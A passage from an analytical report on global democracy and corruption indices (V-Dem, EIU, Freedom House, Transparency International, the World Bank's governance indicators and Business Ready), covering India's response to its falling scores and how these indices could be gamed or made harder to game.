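The Legislative Department's briefing papers largely agreed with the critics. One stated that "India's investigating agencies have become politicised". Another, on the Democracy Index, warned that "law-breakers become law-makers" and linked criminal politicians to undeclared money at elections. When asked for its view, the Election Commission sent 14 pages that praised the scale of Indian elections but repeated its proposals to limit party spending. It also warned that undeclared money could reach parties through electoral bonds,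 which allowed anonymous donations until the Supreme Court struck them down in 2024.

The department was also responsible for the Rule of Law Index until September 2020. The index, published by the American non-profit World Justice Project, ranked India 62nd in 2017 and 69th in 2020. In response, the briefing paper cited two anti-corruption laws, including a whistleblower protection act that the government has still not brought into force. Like Uganda's anti-corruption laws, the act would count towards a de jure score although it protects nobody. India had fallen to 79th by 2024.

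These papers make it harder to dismiss the indices as foreign prejudice, because the papers' writers worked for the government and had strong reasons to reach a different view. But the papers are not strong independent evidence. The Reporters' Collective could not establish who wrote them, and found that one paper contained passages copied from a legal news site and attributed a columnist's words to B. R. Ambedkar, the chief architect of India's constitution. The writers may therefore have repeated published criticism without checking it.

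The papers led to little action. Most officials stayed away from a meeting on the Democracy Index in June 2021. The education department asked the others to drop adult literacy from the list of parameters, and a senior Law Ministry official invited ministries to propose measures, such as GDP growth, that would better reflect India's progress. The Legislative Department tried to hand the index to another ministry, but none would take it. The index was still on the programme's list in December 2025, which had shrunk to 26 indices and 17 ministries, according to Vision IAS's *Government monitors 26 global indices under GIRG framework* (2025).

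### The economic advisers' paper

Indian ministers publicly dismissed the ratings. After Freedom House downgraded India to "partly free" in March 2021 and V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral autocracy, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of "self-appointed custodians of the world". But inside the finance ministry, the adviser Sanjeev Sanyal had already prepared a 36-page presentation on how such ratings might harm India.

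He later set out the argument in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (Sanyal and Arora, 2022), a paper for the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, which carries a note that neither the council nor the government endorses its contents. Sanyal and Arora explain that Freedom House, the EIU and V-Dem all feed into the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which credit rating agencies use to judge how well a country is run. They estimate that these indicators account for 18 to 20 per cent of a sovereign rating, which affects what a government pays to borrow.

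That is a plausible reason to care, but any one democracy index has little effect because the Worldwide Governance Indicators combine many sources. S&P raised India's rating from BBB− to BBB in August 2025 while its V-Dem score was still falling.

Sanyal and Arora's most persuasive criticism is of the EIU. Its experts answer 60 questions, most of which are scored 0, 0.5 or 1. About 15 of the 60 should rely on opinion polls where polls exist. The main source, the World Values Survey, had last reported on India in 2012. Yet India's score for political culture, a category with many questions about public attitudes, rose from 5.00 in 2012 to 6.25 in 2014 and was back at 5.00 by 2020. Each change amounts to a total of one point across the category's eight questions. The experts may have changed only their answers to questions that don't rely on polls, but readers cannot tell whether they did.

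The larger fall came in civil liberties, where India dropped from 9.41 in 2014 to 5.59 in 2020, or from 16 points out of 17 to 9.5. In 2021 the EIU gave India 6.18 in this category and Hong Kong 8.53, which is hard to defend because China had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong the year before.

Other comparisons in the paper are weaker. Sanyal and Arora find it odd that V-Dem places Kosovo and Timor-Leste above India, since both became independent only recently, but a young democracy can hold clean elections. They also call it arbitrary that Freedom House rated India partly free in 1991–96, which they describe as years of economic liberalisation. In those years a former prime minister was also assassinated, there were insurgencies in Punjab and Kashmir, and riots followed the destruction of the Babri mosque in 1992.

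Sanyal and Arora recommended that the government ask the World Bank to demand more transparency from the think tanks it relies on, and that independent Indian think tanks produce their own indices to end a Western "monopoly".

### The reported home-made index

There is less evidence for an official Indian democracy index than for the rest of the campaign. The Wire's *Govt Hires ORF to Make New Democracy Ratings Index* relays a 2024 Al Jazeera report that the government had turned to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank that works closely with it, for the index. An unnamed official expected the rankings "in a few weeks". openDemocracy also relies on an unnamed official and dates the project's start to early 2023. The Reporters' Collective could not confirm the story from documents, and ORF does not appear to have published the index.

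The dashboard's feature for building indices and the advisers' call for Indian alternatives make the reports credible, but neither proves that the government commissioned such an index. If it did, the plan fits the fourth route, discrediting an index and replacing it. A new index would be gaming if its designers chose questions because of the rank those questions would give India, but not merely because it was Indian.

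A different Indian ranking, the Responsible Nations Index, did appear in January 2026. The World Intellectual Foundation launched it with Jawaharlal Nehru University and the Indian Institute of Management Mumbai, both public institutions, as News On AIR's *World Intellectual Foundation to launch Responsible Nations Index on Jan 19* (2026) announced. According to ThePrint, the index covers citizens' well-being and care for the environment, among other things, and ranks India 16th of 154 countries, ahead of France, Germany and the United States. It does not measure democracy, so it cannot replace the V-Dem or EIU indices, though a government could quote it in their place.

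### How V-Dem turns opinions into a score

Whether India's government was resisting criticism or correcting an error depends on how accurate the experts' scores are. V-Dem has the most elaborate method of the three producers. For questions that call for judgement, it generally asks five experts per country, about two-thirds of whom are citizens or residents. For example, each expert chooses from a scale of described answers to rate how far the election authority can apply the law without government interference.

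Experts may see the same facts and still choose different answers, because one is stricter than another. V-Dem therefore does not simply average the answers. It uses a latent-variable model, which treats the true condition as a quantity that nobody observes directly and works out which value best explains the answers. In simplified notation:

probability that an expert answers k or higher = Φ(βz − c)

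Here z is the country's true level, c is the point at which this expert starts giving the answer k, and β is the expert's reliability. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. For example, suppose two experts with β = 1 rate a country at z = 0.5. The lenient expert starts giving a 3 at c = 0, and the strict one at c = 1. The chance of a 3 or higher is Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent, for the lenient expert and Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent, for the strict one. If the lenient expert answers 3 and the strict one answers 2, the model can attribute the difference to their standards. It gives less weight to experts whose answers follow the estimated levels poorly.

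To estimate how strict each expert is, V-Dem needs cases that several experts have rated, so some experts score more than one country. This links the scales used in different places. V-Dem also asks experts to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone reads the same facts, so any difference in the ratings must come from the experts' standards or from error. V-Dem's model produces a range of likely values for each country and year. V-Dem publishes the middle value with an interval that should contain the true value about 68 per cent of the time. The interval widens when experts disagree or when few have answered.

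The electoral democracy index combines five components built from such estimates and from facts. Sanyal and Arora reproduce India's figures from the 2022 edition:

| Component | 2013 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population with the vote | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Elected officials | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Clean elections | 0.785 | 0.529 | 0.552 |
| Freedom of association | 0.863 | 0.732 | 0.720 |
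| Freedom of expression | 0.882 | 0.524 | 0.598 |
| **Electoral democracy index** | **0.695** | **0.415** | **0.444** |

The first two components record formal rules and did not move. India's entire decline came from the other three, which depend on experts.

### Babones's objections and V-Dem's replies

The sociologist Salvatore Babones, an American-born critic of the rankings who became a regular commentator in the Indian media, builds his case on this split. His *Inside the V-Dem Rankings* points out that 174 countries, including China and North Korea, received full marks for universal suffrage in the 2022 report, and that 131, including Cuba and Syria, received full marks for elected officials. India thus gets no advantage from elections in which hundreds of millions of people have a real choice, and almost all the difference between countries comes from opinion.

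He also questions how much the experts know. He told openDemocracy that none of them had sat on India's election commission or interviewed its members. In his view, they report only an impression, which worsened when a party they disliked came to power. "The only change is that the experts are now depressed," he said. Outsiders cannot check this suspicion because V-Dem keeps the experts' names secret.

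V-Dem's formula partly answers the first objection. The index averages two figures, a weighted mean of the five components and their product. If a country has perfect scores on the two components for formal rules but zero on the other three, the product is zero and the final score is only 0.125. One-party states therefore gain little from full marks for suffrage. Babones is right that the ranking depends mainly on judgement, but a measure confined to formal rules would give North Korea and India similar scores.

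He also notes that V-Dem rated India's 2019 election as less free and fair than its elections in 1976, when the government had suspended voting and imprisoned more than 100,000 opponents under emergency rule. The 1976 score probably describes the 1971 vote, because experts judge an election for the year in which it takes place and V-Dem carries the result forward until the next one. V-Dem's overall index did fall sharply during emergency rule.

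Staffan Lindberg, then V-Dem's director, defended the secrecy in a late 2024 interview with openDemocracy, saying that Swedish and European law obliges the institute to protect its experts because they may be in danger. V-Dem did name its advisory board members, and he said that both Indian professors on the board asked to leave after harassment from the ruling party and its supporters. This is one side's account, but the Indian government has listed the contributors to another index in its files, which strengthens the argument for keeping V-Dem's experts anonymous. V-Dem releases the experts' individual answers without their names, so critics can test the answers even though they cannot vet the experts.

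The charge that experts became gloomier is the hardest to answer, because the model can correct for a strict expert more easily than for one who becomes stricter over time. The lenient expert described earlier, whose threshold for giving a 3 is c = 0, has a 69 per cent chance of giving a 3 to a country at z = 0.5. If the threshold rises to c = 0.5 and the country does not change, the chance drops to 50 per cent. A model that assumes a constant threshold would then show the country declining from 0.5 to 0. If all five experts shift together, their agreement makes this false decline look well established.

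India's figures offer some evidence against the idea that experts simply became more pessimistic about the country in general, which might have lowered every score. Freedom of expression fell by 0.28 points between 2013 and 2021, but V-Dem's measure of judicial constraints on the government fell by only 0.07. Freedom of expression also rose by 0.07 between 2020 and 2021 under the same prime minister. This uneven pattern is not conclusive, because experts might have been most pessimistic about whatever newspapers covered most.

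Freedom House and the EIU also recorded a decline, but this is weaker confirmation than two independent findings would be, because the EIU told the Indian diplomats that it draws on Freedom House, among others. The producers also disagree about how far India fell. For 2021, the EIU ranked it 46th and still called it a democracy, while V-Dem ranked it 100th on its electoral index.

### Objective indicators and subtle methods

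Political scientists have had the same argument about democracy worldwide. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined indicators that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade, although expert-coded indices showed one. They suggest that experts' standards may have shifted as news about democratic decline multiplied. They accept that rulers may be undermining democracy almost entirely in ways that only judgement can detect, but think that existing evidence does not justify that conclusion.

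Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help to run V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argue that objective indicators cover only part of democracy and miss the methods today's rulers prefer, such as pressure on broadcasters or selective prosecution. Rulers can also game these indicators. A president who knows that observers count cancelled elections can go ahead with an election but tilt it beforehand. Knutsen and colleagues also looked for the suspected drift in V-Dem's data and reported little sign of it.

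Indian elections give some support to both expert judgment and objective indicators as measures of democracy. In 1977 Indira Gandhi called an election after nearly two years of emergency rule and lost. An indicator that counts defeats of the ruling party would have rated India a healthy democracy, although the government had only just released its opponents from prison. In 2024 Narendra Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority and had to govern with allies. Experts who describe that contest as badly unfair have to explain the result, although an opposition can sometimes win an unfair contest.

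A flat world average is compatible with a steep decline in India, so Little and Meng's finding does not show that India's scores are wrong. Several tests could help distinguish a change in experts' standards from a real decline in democracy. V-Dem could ask the same experts to rate the same vignettes about invented countries every few years. If the ratings fell, the experts' standards would have risen. Researchers could also track subtle methods of weakening democracy directly, by counting tax raids on newsrooms and prosecutions of opposition politicians and measuring how long courts take over cases against the government. And if experts are detecting real damage early, the countries they mark down should later do worse than other countries on the objective indicators too, with fewer defeats for ruling parties and more broken term limits. If no such difference appeared after ten or fifteen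 years, Little and Meng's explanation would look much stronger.

### India's latest scores

India has continued to fall in V-Dem's data. Outlook India's *India’s V-Dem Score Hits Lowest Since 1975* (2026) reports that for 2025 India scored 0.38 on the electoral democracy index, ranking 106th of 179 countries, and 0.26 on the liberal democracy index, ranking 105th. A year earlier it had ranked 105th and 100th respectively, The Wire reported. V-Dem re-estimates past years in every edition, so the 0.38 is not directly comparable with the figures in the table above, but the direction is the same. The Wire's *Democracy Declines Globally, India Among Largest Electoral Autocracies* quotes the 2026 V-Dem report as citing harassment of critical journalists and attacks on civil society and the opposition.

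The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI) also describes continued backsliding, but gives India 6.10 out of 10 for its political system and ranks it 49th of 137 countries. The BTI leaves out the long-established rich democracies, which makes India's rank look better compared with its V-Dem rank. Six years of GIRG have not visibly improved India's standing on democracy, though the government could claim more success with its audience at home. In December 2025, Newsreel Asia's *India’s Move Toward ‘Data Nationalism’ and Post-Truth Governance* (2025) reported that the environment ministry had told Parliament it accepted no external ranking as a basis for policy. In the same period, another minister described the efforts of 17 ministries to improve India's position in 26 such rankings.

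### Freedom House loses its American money

Lindberg told openDemocracy that mainly supporters of the ruling parties attacked the rankings in Turkey and Hungary, whereas in India the government did so openly. None of these three governments could cut off the producers' income, but the United States could. Freedom House had long received most of its revenue from American government grants, and it lost much of that money when the Trump administration froze foreign aid in early 2025 and then ended most aid programmes. It had to cut staff and projects but still published its annual ratings that February.

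The administration cut aid to thousands of organisations, and nothing in the timing suggests that it was punishing Freedom House for a score, so this was not gaming. Sanyal nevertheless welcomed the cuts as the collapse of a "Deep State" network of influence. The cuts exposed a weakness that India had not found in its campaign: Freedom House had depended on funding from the United States, one of the governments it rates. The EIU could politely decline the High Commission's data because its income did not depend on India.

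## Corruption rankings built on perceptions

Freedom House, the EIU and V-Dem also supply ratings to two widely cited measures of corruption: Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index and the control of corruption score in the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. Both measures combine opinions, mostly gathered by other organisations, rather than direct evidence of bribery. A government can therefore raise its score only by changing those opinions.

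### How Transparency International reaches a score

The 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index, published in February 2026, uses 13 sources from 12 institutions. It accepts only ratings by country experts or business people, according to Transparency International's guide to the method, *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025*. For example, it uses the World Justice Project's answers from experts but not those from the public.

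The sources use different scales, so Transparency International converts them to a common one. Once every scale runs from more corruption to less, the formula is:

converted score = 45 + 20 × (country's rating − source's baseline mean) ÷ source's baseline standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a source's ratings are spread. If a source has a baseline mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a country it rates 6 is half a standard deviation above the mean and gets 55. The baseline stays fixed, so a country's score does not fall just because others improve. Scores from before 2012 are not comparable from year to year, according to Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025). A country needs scores from at least three sources, and its final score is their simple average, rounded to a whole number.

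Malaysia scored 52 in the 2025 edition, up from 50, and rose from 57th place to 54th, Malaysiakini reported. Its score combines nine of the index's 13 sources: three expert assessments (the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, V-Dem and the World Justice Project), three risk-rating firms (the EIU, the PRS Group and S&P Global) and three surveys of executives (by the business school IMD, the World Economic Forum and the Political and Economic Risk Consultancy, or PERC). The other four sources cover only African countries, members of the European Union or the OECD, formerly communist countries, or poor countries eligible for cheap World Bank finance.

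Malaysia's score, an average of nine sources, rose from 50 to 52, so the source scores rose by about 18 points in total, or between 9 and 27 allowing for rounding. None of the gain came from S&P Global, because Transparency International reused that firm's rating from the previous edition. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported notable increases in two surveys of business people. If only those two had changed, they would have risen by an average of about nine points.

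One analyst's judgement can matter as much. The EIU rates corruption in whole numbers from 0 to 4. If the standard deviation of its ratings is one grade, moving Malaysia up a grade adds 20 points to its converted EIU score. The final average rises by one-ninth of that, or 2.2 points, which is more than Malaysia's whole rise from 50 to 52.

Transparency International publishes a margin of error that reflects how much a country's sources disagree. If Malaysia's nine scores had a standard deviation of 9 points, the standard error of their average would be 9 ÷ √9 = 3, and a 90 per cent interval would extend about five points either way. The change between two years is more certain than this suggests, since a source that is always too harsh will be too harsh in both. But a two-point change is still small compared with the disagreement among the sources.

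A score can also change because a source disappears. Transparency International lists six sources for Armenia, including Freedom House's *Nations in Transit*, which stopped appearing in 2025. If a country's six sources average 45 and one that gave it 55 is discontinued, the remaining five average 43. The country loses two points even though none of the remaining scores has changed.

### The World Bank's weights and margins

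The World Bank draws on a larger pool of 35 sources, including surveys of ordinary households, for its six governance scores. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, set out the method. The Bank first converts each answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages a source's answers on the same subject. It then combines the sources with a model that closely resembles the one Høyland and colleagues applied to Doing Business:

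y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is a source's rating of a country, g the country's true level and ε the source's error, while α and β adjust for the source's scale. If σ is the typical size of a source's error, its weight and the margin of error of the final score are:

weight = (1 ÷ σ²) ÷ (1 + sum of 1 ÷ σ² over all sources)

margin = 1.64 ÷ √(1 + sum of 1 ÷ σ² over all sources)

If a country has three sources with a σ of 1 and a fourth, more precise source with a σ of 0.5, the values of 1 ÷ σ² are 1, 1, 1 and 4. These add up to 7, and the formula adds 1 to give a divisor of 8. The precise source therefore gets a weight of 4 ÷ 8, or one half, and each of the others gets one eighth. The margin is 1.64 ÷ √8, or 0.58, on a scale that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. If the model's assumptions hold, the true level has a 90 per cent chance of being within 0.58 of the score.

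These margins rule out many of the comparisons that newspapers make. Jiang and colleagues counted a change as significant only if a country's intervals for 2004 and 2024 did not overlap. By this strict test, even over twenty years, only about 7 per cent of countries improved on a typical governance score and about 6 per cent declined.

The Bank revised the method in December 2025. The old model set the world average to zero every year, so a country's score showed only how it compared with others. The new one lets the average move and keeps each source's weight and scale constant over time. The Bank also publishes a score from 0 to 100. A country would score 0 if every globally representative source gave it the worst possible rating, and 100 if they all gave it the best.

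In the revision, the Bank also added three household surveys, the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer. It dropped an American report on human trafficking and a French database because national governments produce them. It also dropped PERC because its survey was not designed to compare countries. Transparency International still uses PERC, including for Malaysia. The Bank recalculated every score back to 1996, so scores from old editions are not comparable with those in the new one.

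When Transparency International announced the results of its *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), it declared that corruption was worsening globally. Jiang and colleagues found no clear world trend in control of corruption between 1996 and 2024. The two findings cover different periods and use different sources, so they could both be right about opinion, but neither measure can show whether officials are taking more bribes.

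### Why producers use opinions

Bribery is hard to measure directly because the people involved hide it, and the number of prosecutions depends on how hard the police look. Jiang and colleagues add that firms and citizens act on what they expect from officials, so expectations matter even when they are wrong. They also argue that opinions are harder for a government to game than a checklist of laws. This is true of reforms made only on paper, but less obviously true of attempts to influence the data sources.

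GSDRC's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* summarises several objections that critics have raised to the World Bank's indicators, including that the sources are not independent. Analysts read the same newspapers and one another's reports, and some organisations deliberately use the same questions. The African Development Bank rewrote its questionnaire to match the World Bank's, and Transparency International uses both. The World Bank excludes expert assessments that explicitly draw on existing ratings, but it cannot stop analysts from being influenced by what they remember of a country's place in the Corruption Perceptions Index.

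Shared errors make a score look more precise than it is. With nine independent sources, each with σ = 1, the Bank's formula gives a margin of 1.64 ÷ √10, or 0.52. If those nine sources only repeat three independent opinions, the margin should be 1.64 ÷ √4, or 0.82. Sources that make the same mistake also agree more, so the model may give them more weight.

Another objection is the "halo effect", in which a country's prosperity or recent growth improves people's opinion of its government. An executive whose firm is doing well may think better of the officials it deals with. The effect is hard to test by comparing countries, because rich countries may really have less bribery.

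Old information is a problem for the Corruption Perceptions Index, as it was for Liberia's scorecard. The S&P Global ratings in the 2025 edition cover October to December 2023, so they were more than two years old when Transparency International published the results.

Corruption prosecutions can raise a country's rating in one source and lower it in another. The Bertelsmann index gives its highest mark to countries that rigorously prosecute corrupt officeholders, whose cases "always attract adverse publicity". The World Economic Forum asks executives how common bribes are. A series of big trials should raise the Bertelsmann rating, but it could lower the Forum's if executives learn of cases that are new to them.

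### What Indonesian villagers noticed

Testing how accurate such opinions are requires a separate measure of corruption. Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, developed one for 477 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each had received money from a national programme to build a short road of rock, sand and gravel, typically for about $8,800. A village committee bought the materials and hired the workers.

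When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in every road and measured the materials in them. Surveyors asked suppliers in neighbouring villages about prices and workers about their pay. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had really cost, then compared the estimate with the spending the committee had reported. He also had four test roads built to measure how much material is lost to ordinary wastage. After he allowed for this wastage, about 24 per cent of the reported spending was unaccounted for on average.

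In a separate survey, 3,691 villagers said how likely they thought it was that there was corruption in the road project. Their answers were only weakly related to the missing spending. If missing spending rose by a tenth, from 24 to about 26.4 per cent, the share of villagers who suspected any corruption rose by only 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 36 per cent. To check whether errors in his own measurements had hidden a stronger link, Olken split the holes and price quotations into two sets and used one to correct the other, but the link became only slightly stronger.

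The way committees hid the theft helps explain the result. Villagers know what gravel costs, and they were more suspicious where the committee had reported inflated prices, but they could not see how much gravel lay under the surface. On average, committees reported prices that were about right and hid almost all the missing money by inflating quantities.

Villagers' opinions were also biased. Among people judging the same road, men and the better educated reported more corruption. Ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption than uniform ones but had less money missing, so a researcher relying on perceptions would have got the relationship backwards. Olken suggests that distrust made people watch the project more closely. In the more mixed villages, 36 per cent of residents trusted their neighbours, compared with 52 per cent elsewhere, and attendance at meetings where the committee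 accounted for its spending was 22 per cent higher.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in which raising the chance of a government audit in some villages from 4 to 100 per cent reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Villagers' perceptions improved much less, and in most tests the change was not distinguishable from zero. In other villages, researchers handed out hundreds of invitations to accountability meetings. This had almost no effect on the missing money, but perceived corruption rose, and the rise was statistically significant in some tests. Publicity about how officials spend money can therefore make corruption look worse when it has not grown.

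Judging corruption in a country is different from judging it in a village road project. Professional analysts know more than villagers about public finance, though they are further from the transactions. Differences between countries may also be large enough for everyone to notice, unlike those between Javanese villages. Olken's results therefore give more reason to doubt that small changes in a ranking are meaningful than to doubt that its top and bottom differ.

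### Experts and households in Africa

Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2010), in *Are International Databases on Corruption Reliable*, tested experts' opinions about petty corruption against people's own experience of it. They used surveys that asked more than 35,000 people in eight African countries about their dealings with officials, and a "mirror survey" that asked 350 experts for their opinions on the same subject. Both kinds of survey took place between 2001 and 2003, and the experts came from rich countries as well as from Africa, according to innovations-report's *Reliability of corruption indicators in relation to development aid*.

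Razafindrakoto and Roubaud concluded that the experts had clearly misjudged the problem. The comparison is fair because the experts and the households were describing the same kind of corruption in the same countries and years, but it covers less than the international indices do. A household knows whether a clerk demanded money for a document, but not whether a minister took a share of a contract. Experts who are wrong about bribes to clerks may still be right about corruption among ministers.

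Household surveys can also be biased, because people may be unwilling to admit to an interviewer that they paid a bribe, especially if the interviewer works for the state. Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2019), in *'Fear of the State' in governance surveys*, investigated whether this biases surveys run by government bodies in Africa. If people do hide bribes, some of the apparent error in the experts' judgement is actually error in the households' answers.

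### The defence by Kaufmann and Kraay

Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, who created the Worldwide Governance Indicators with a colleague, have defended them against critics for years. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007), in *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, answered 11 criticisms from four papers and rejected them all as conceptually wrong or unsupported by evidence. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, returned to the problem of correlated errors and the choice of weights.

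The World Bank's latest tests show that the broad pattern of scores does not depend on any single source or choice of weights. Jiang and colleagues recalculated the scores 35 times, leaving out a different source each time, and the results had correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 with the full version. Giving every source equal weight produced correlations of at least 0.97.

These tests cannot rule out an error that most sources share. If analysts everywhere rate rich countries too favorably, removing one analyst's ratings leaves the same error in the other 34 sources. High correlations across some 200 countries are also little help in judging whether one country's small gain is real.

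In another rejoinder, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi point out that different aspects of governance are highly correlated across countries. Good institutions may support one another, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. The revised method also raises the correlation by construction, because the Bank can now count one indicator towards two governance scores.

The strongest point in the defence is that the producers publish their margins of error and advise against overusing the scores. Jiang and colleagues say the scores are a starting point for closer study of a country and are not designed to evaluate particular reforms. Direct measures have errors too, which is why Olken made an allowance for wasted sand. But users of the scores often ignore the producers' advice, including when they set a pass mark for American aid.

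### Working on opinion

Malaysiakini's *CPI achievement reflects strong political will, governance reforms* reports that Azam Baki, the head of Malaysia's anti-corruption commission, welcomed the country's score of 52 and spoke of raising it to 56 the following year. He said he was looking at the score more than the ranking. Four more points would require a combined 36 points across the nine sources, twice the increase officials had just celebrated.

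The commission could pursue that target by catching more bribe-takers, but it cannot use the score to check whether it has succeeded. The score's nine sources record judgements about corruption, and none measures how many people in a sample of the Malaysian public paid a bribe in the past year. Bernama accurately described the higher score as a rise in confidence, but it is not evidence that bribery fell. Raymon Ram, president of Transparency International's Malaysian branch, warned that the improvement should not lead to complacency.

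A government could also try to influence opinion directly, by hiring public-relations firms or briefing the analysts whose ratings go into the index. Some sources would be much easier to influence than others. PERC had at least 100 respondents in most countries, the World Justice Project averages about 29 expert responses per country, and the Bertelsmann index relies on two experts. At the EIU, an analyst covers at most two or three countries. Transparency International gives all these sources the same weight, so persuading one EIU analyst could raise a country's score as much as persuading a hundred executives.

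The organisations have safeguards against this. The second Bertelsmann expert rates the country independently before regional coordinators compare the results, and the EIU reviews its analysts' reports before publication. Surveys of executives depend on the local institutes that run them. The World Economic Forum's partners include economics departments at national universities, which some governments have influence over, although the Forum gives its partners detailed rules for choosing respondents.

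There is little evidence that such campaigns raise corruption scores. Malaysia's score rose, but this could reflect better government, a stronger economy, good publicity or ordinary fluctuations in a few ratings. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need the ratings from each source, the dates of any briefings and repeated household surveys on bribes. If the ratings rose soon after the briefings but just as many households reported paying bribes, persuasion would be the most likely explanation.

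## Indices rebuilt to be harder to game

The World Bank replaced Doing Business with an index called Business Ready, which combines firms' reports with experts' accounts of the law. A firm that has obtained a permit can report how long it took, whereas producers of corruption rankings rely on opinion because people hide bribes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, began rating law and practice separately about a decade before Business Ready. Both designs make it harder for a country to look good because of its laws alone, as Uganda did in Global Integrity's overall score.

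### How Business Ready works

The Bank published the first edition in October 2024, covering 50 economies. The second, the World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025), came out on 29 December 2025 and covered 101. The index scores ten topics, from registering a firm to closing an insolvent one. The World Bank's *General Methodology* divides each topic into three parts, called pillars:

1. the regulatory framework, which is mostly a de jure measure of the rules firms have to follow;
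2. public services, meaning what the state provides to help firms comply, such as online registries; and
3. operational efficiency, which covers the time and cost of dealing with the rules in practice.

A topic's score in Business Ready is the average of its scores for three pillars, which are regulatory framework, public services and efficiency. In financial services, for example, Azerbaijan received 94.1 for its regulatory framework, 89.8 for public services and 77.5 for efficiency, for a topic score of 87.2, according to azranking.az's *World Bank's Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan's financial services*. A reform that exists only on paper can still raise a country's score, but adding 15 points to the regulatory framework would add only 5 to the topic score. A country with perfect rules and 40 points on each of the other two pillars would score 60.

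Experts answer the questions on rules and public services. The World Bank measures operational efficiency mainly through its Enterprise Surveys of registered firms, which private contractors carry out. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett had used these surveys to show how poorly Doing Business predicted firms' actual waits. Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires*, a Senegalese news report, puts the total for the 2025 edition at 58,000 firms and 5,000 experts, or about 570 firms and 50 experts per economy.

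To improve its efficiency score by influencing respondents, a government would have to reach many firms. If 50 typical firms in a sample of 500 halved the waits they reported, the average would fall by only 5 per cent.

Experts are an easier target. The Bank usually consults three to five of them on each questionnaire, and as few as two in countries with under a million people. It screens them for independence and experience, and uses the median answer to limit any one person's influence. If five experts say that registering a firm takes 10, 12, 14, 30 and 34 days, the median is 14 and the mean is 20. If a government persuades the last expert to say one day instead, the median drops to 12 and the mean to 13.4. With only three experts, who say 10, 14 and 30 days, the same change to the last answer cuts the median from 14 to 10.

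Two topics, starting a business and insolvency, rely on experts even for operational efficiency, because most firms rarely go through either process and the Bank considers special surveys too expensive. For the 2026 edition, the Bank has also defined the new firm more narrowly. A domestic firm has five shareholders and five employees and is located in the largest business city. This part of the index therefore again describes a hypothetical firm much like the one in Doing Business, although the Bank asks experts how long registration actually takes.

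Governments may also fill in the questionnaires, but the Bank does not count their answers towards the score. If a government's answers conflict with the experts', the Bank invites the experts to review theirs, though they need not change them. This can correct mistakes, such as an answer based on a repealed law. It also lets a government prompt experts to reconsider, which could amount to pressure in a country where contradicting officials is risky.

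### The WilmerHale recommendations

Machen and colleagues, the WilmerHale lawyers who investigated the altered Doing Business data, made 13 recommendations, seven on the index and six on the Bank's culture. Descriptions of Business Ready, including the methodology handbook of the World Bank, show that the Bank adopted several of them:

| Recommendation | What the Bank did for Business Ready |
|---|---|
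| Formalise the procedures for collecting and confirming data, and enforce them | Adopted: it publishes a manual of procedures and a handbook of methods |
| Consider requiring senior approval for changes to the method or publication process | Apparently adopted: it promises clear approval rules, and the chief economist oversees the project |
| Strengthen safeguards on late data changes | Adopted in the computer system, which restricts access, keeps old versions and records changes |
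| Consider keeping rankings within the team until the report is final | Partly unnecessary, because there is no overall ranking, but draft topic scores could still attract pressure |
| Have outsiders audit the data and rankings routinely | Not clearly adopted: outsiders can check the results, but that is not a routine audit |
| Protect the research department from conflicts with advisory work | Partly adopted: the index stays in the research department, but the Bank still advises governments |
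| Consider giving outside researchers the underlying data | Adopted: it publishes detailed data and tools for recalculating the scores |
| Protect the team from pressure by Bank leaders, colleagues and member countries | Adopted in form: the team includes staff responsible for ethics and compliance |

The remaining five recommendations concern the Bank's treatment of its employees. Machen and colleagues wanted the Bank to publicise its protection against retaliation, reintroduce staff to the ethics office and reconsider its use of short contracts. They also suggested that it stop signing agreements that shield departing employees from ethics investigations, and stop wiping phones immediately. There is much less public evidence on whether the Bank did any of this, although fear for their jobs was a main reason staff had gone along with the alterations.

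Norman Loayza, who directed the World Bank's project, said the main failure of Doing Business was that someone had compromised its data, according to Inquirer Business' *World Bank set to launch more robust, transparent business climate rankings*. Unlike the old computer system, the new one should address this problem by recording who changes a country's data after review.

Recording changes or requiring senior approval for them may deter a manager from acting alone, but both do less when the order comes from the top. Required approval might have stopped Simeon Djankov from bringing forward a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors on his own authority in 2019. In 2017, however, the president's aides and the chief executive were looking for a better rank for China, so the requirement would have sent the decision to people who wanted the change.

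Written rules at least give staff something to cite when they resist pressure. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025), written for a sister project that studies regions within countries, has a section on dealing with undue pressure. But a rule against pressure is itself a de jure safeguard, and outsiders will learn how well it works only if an important member country complains about its score and the staff hold firm.

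### What the first results show

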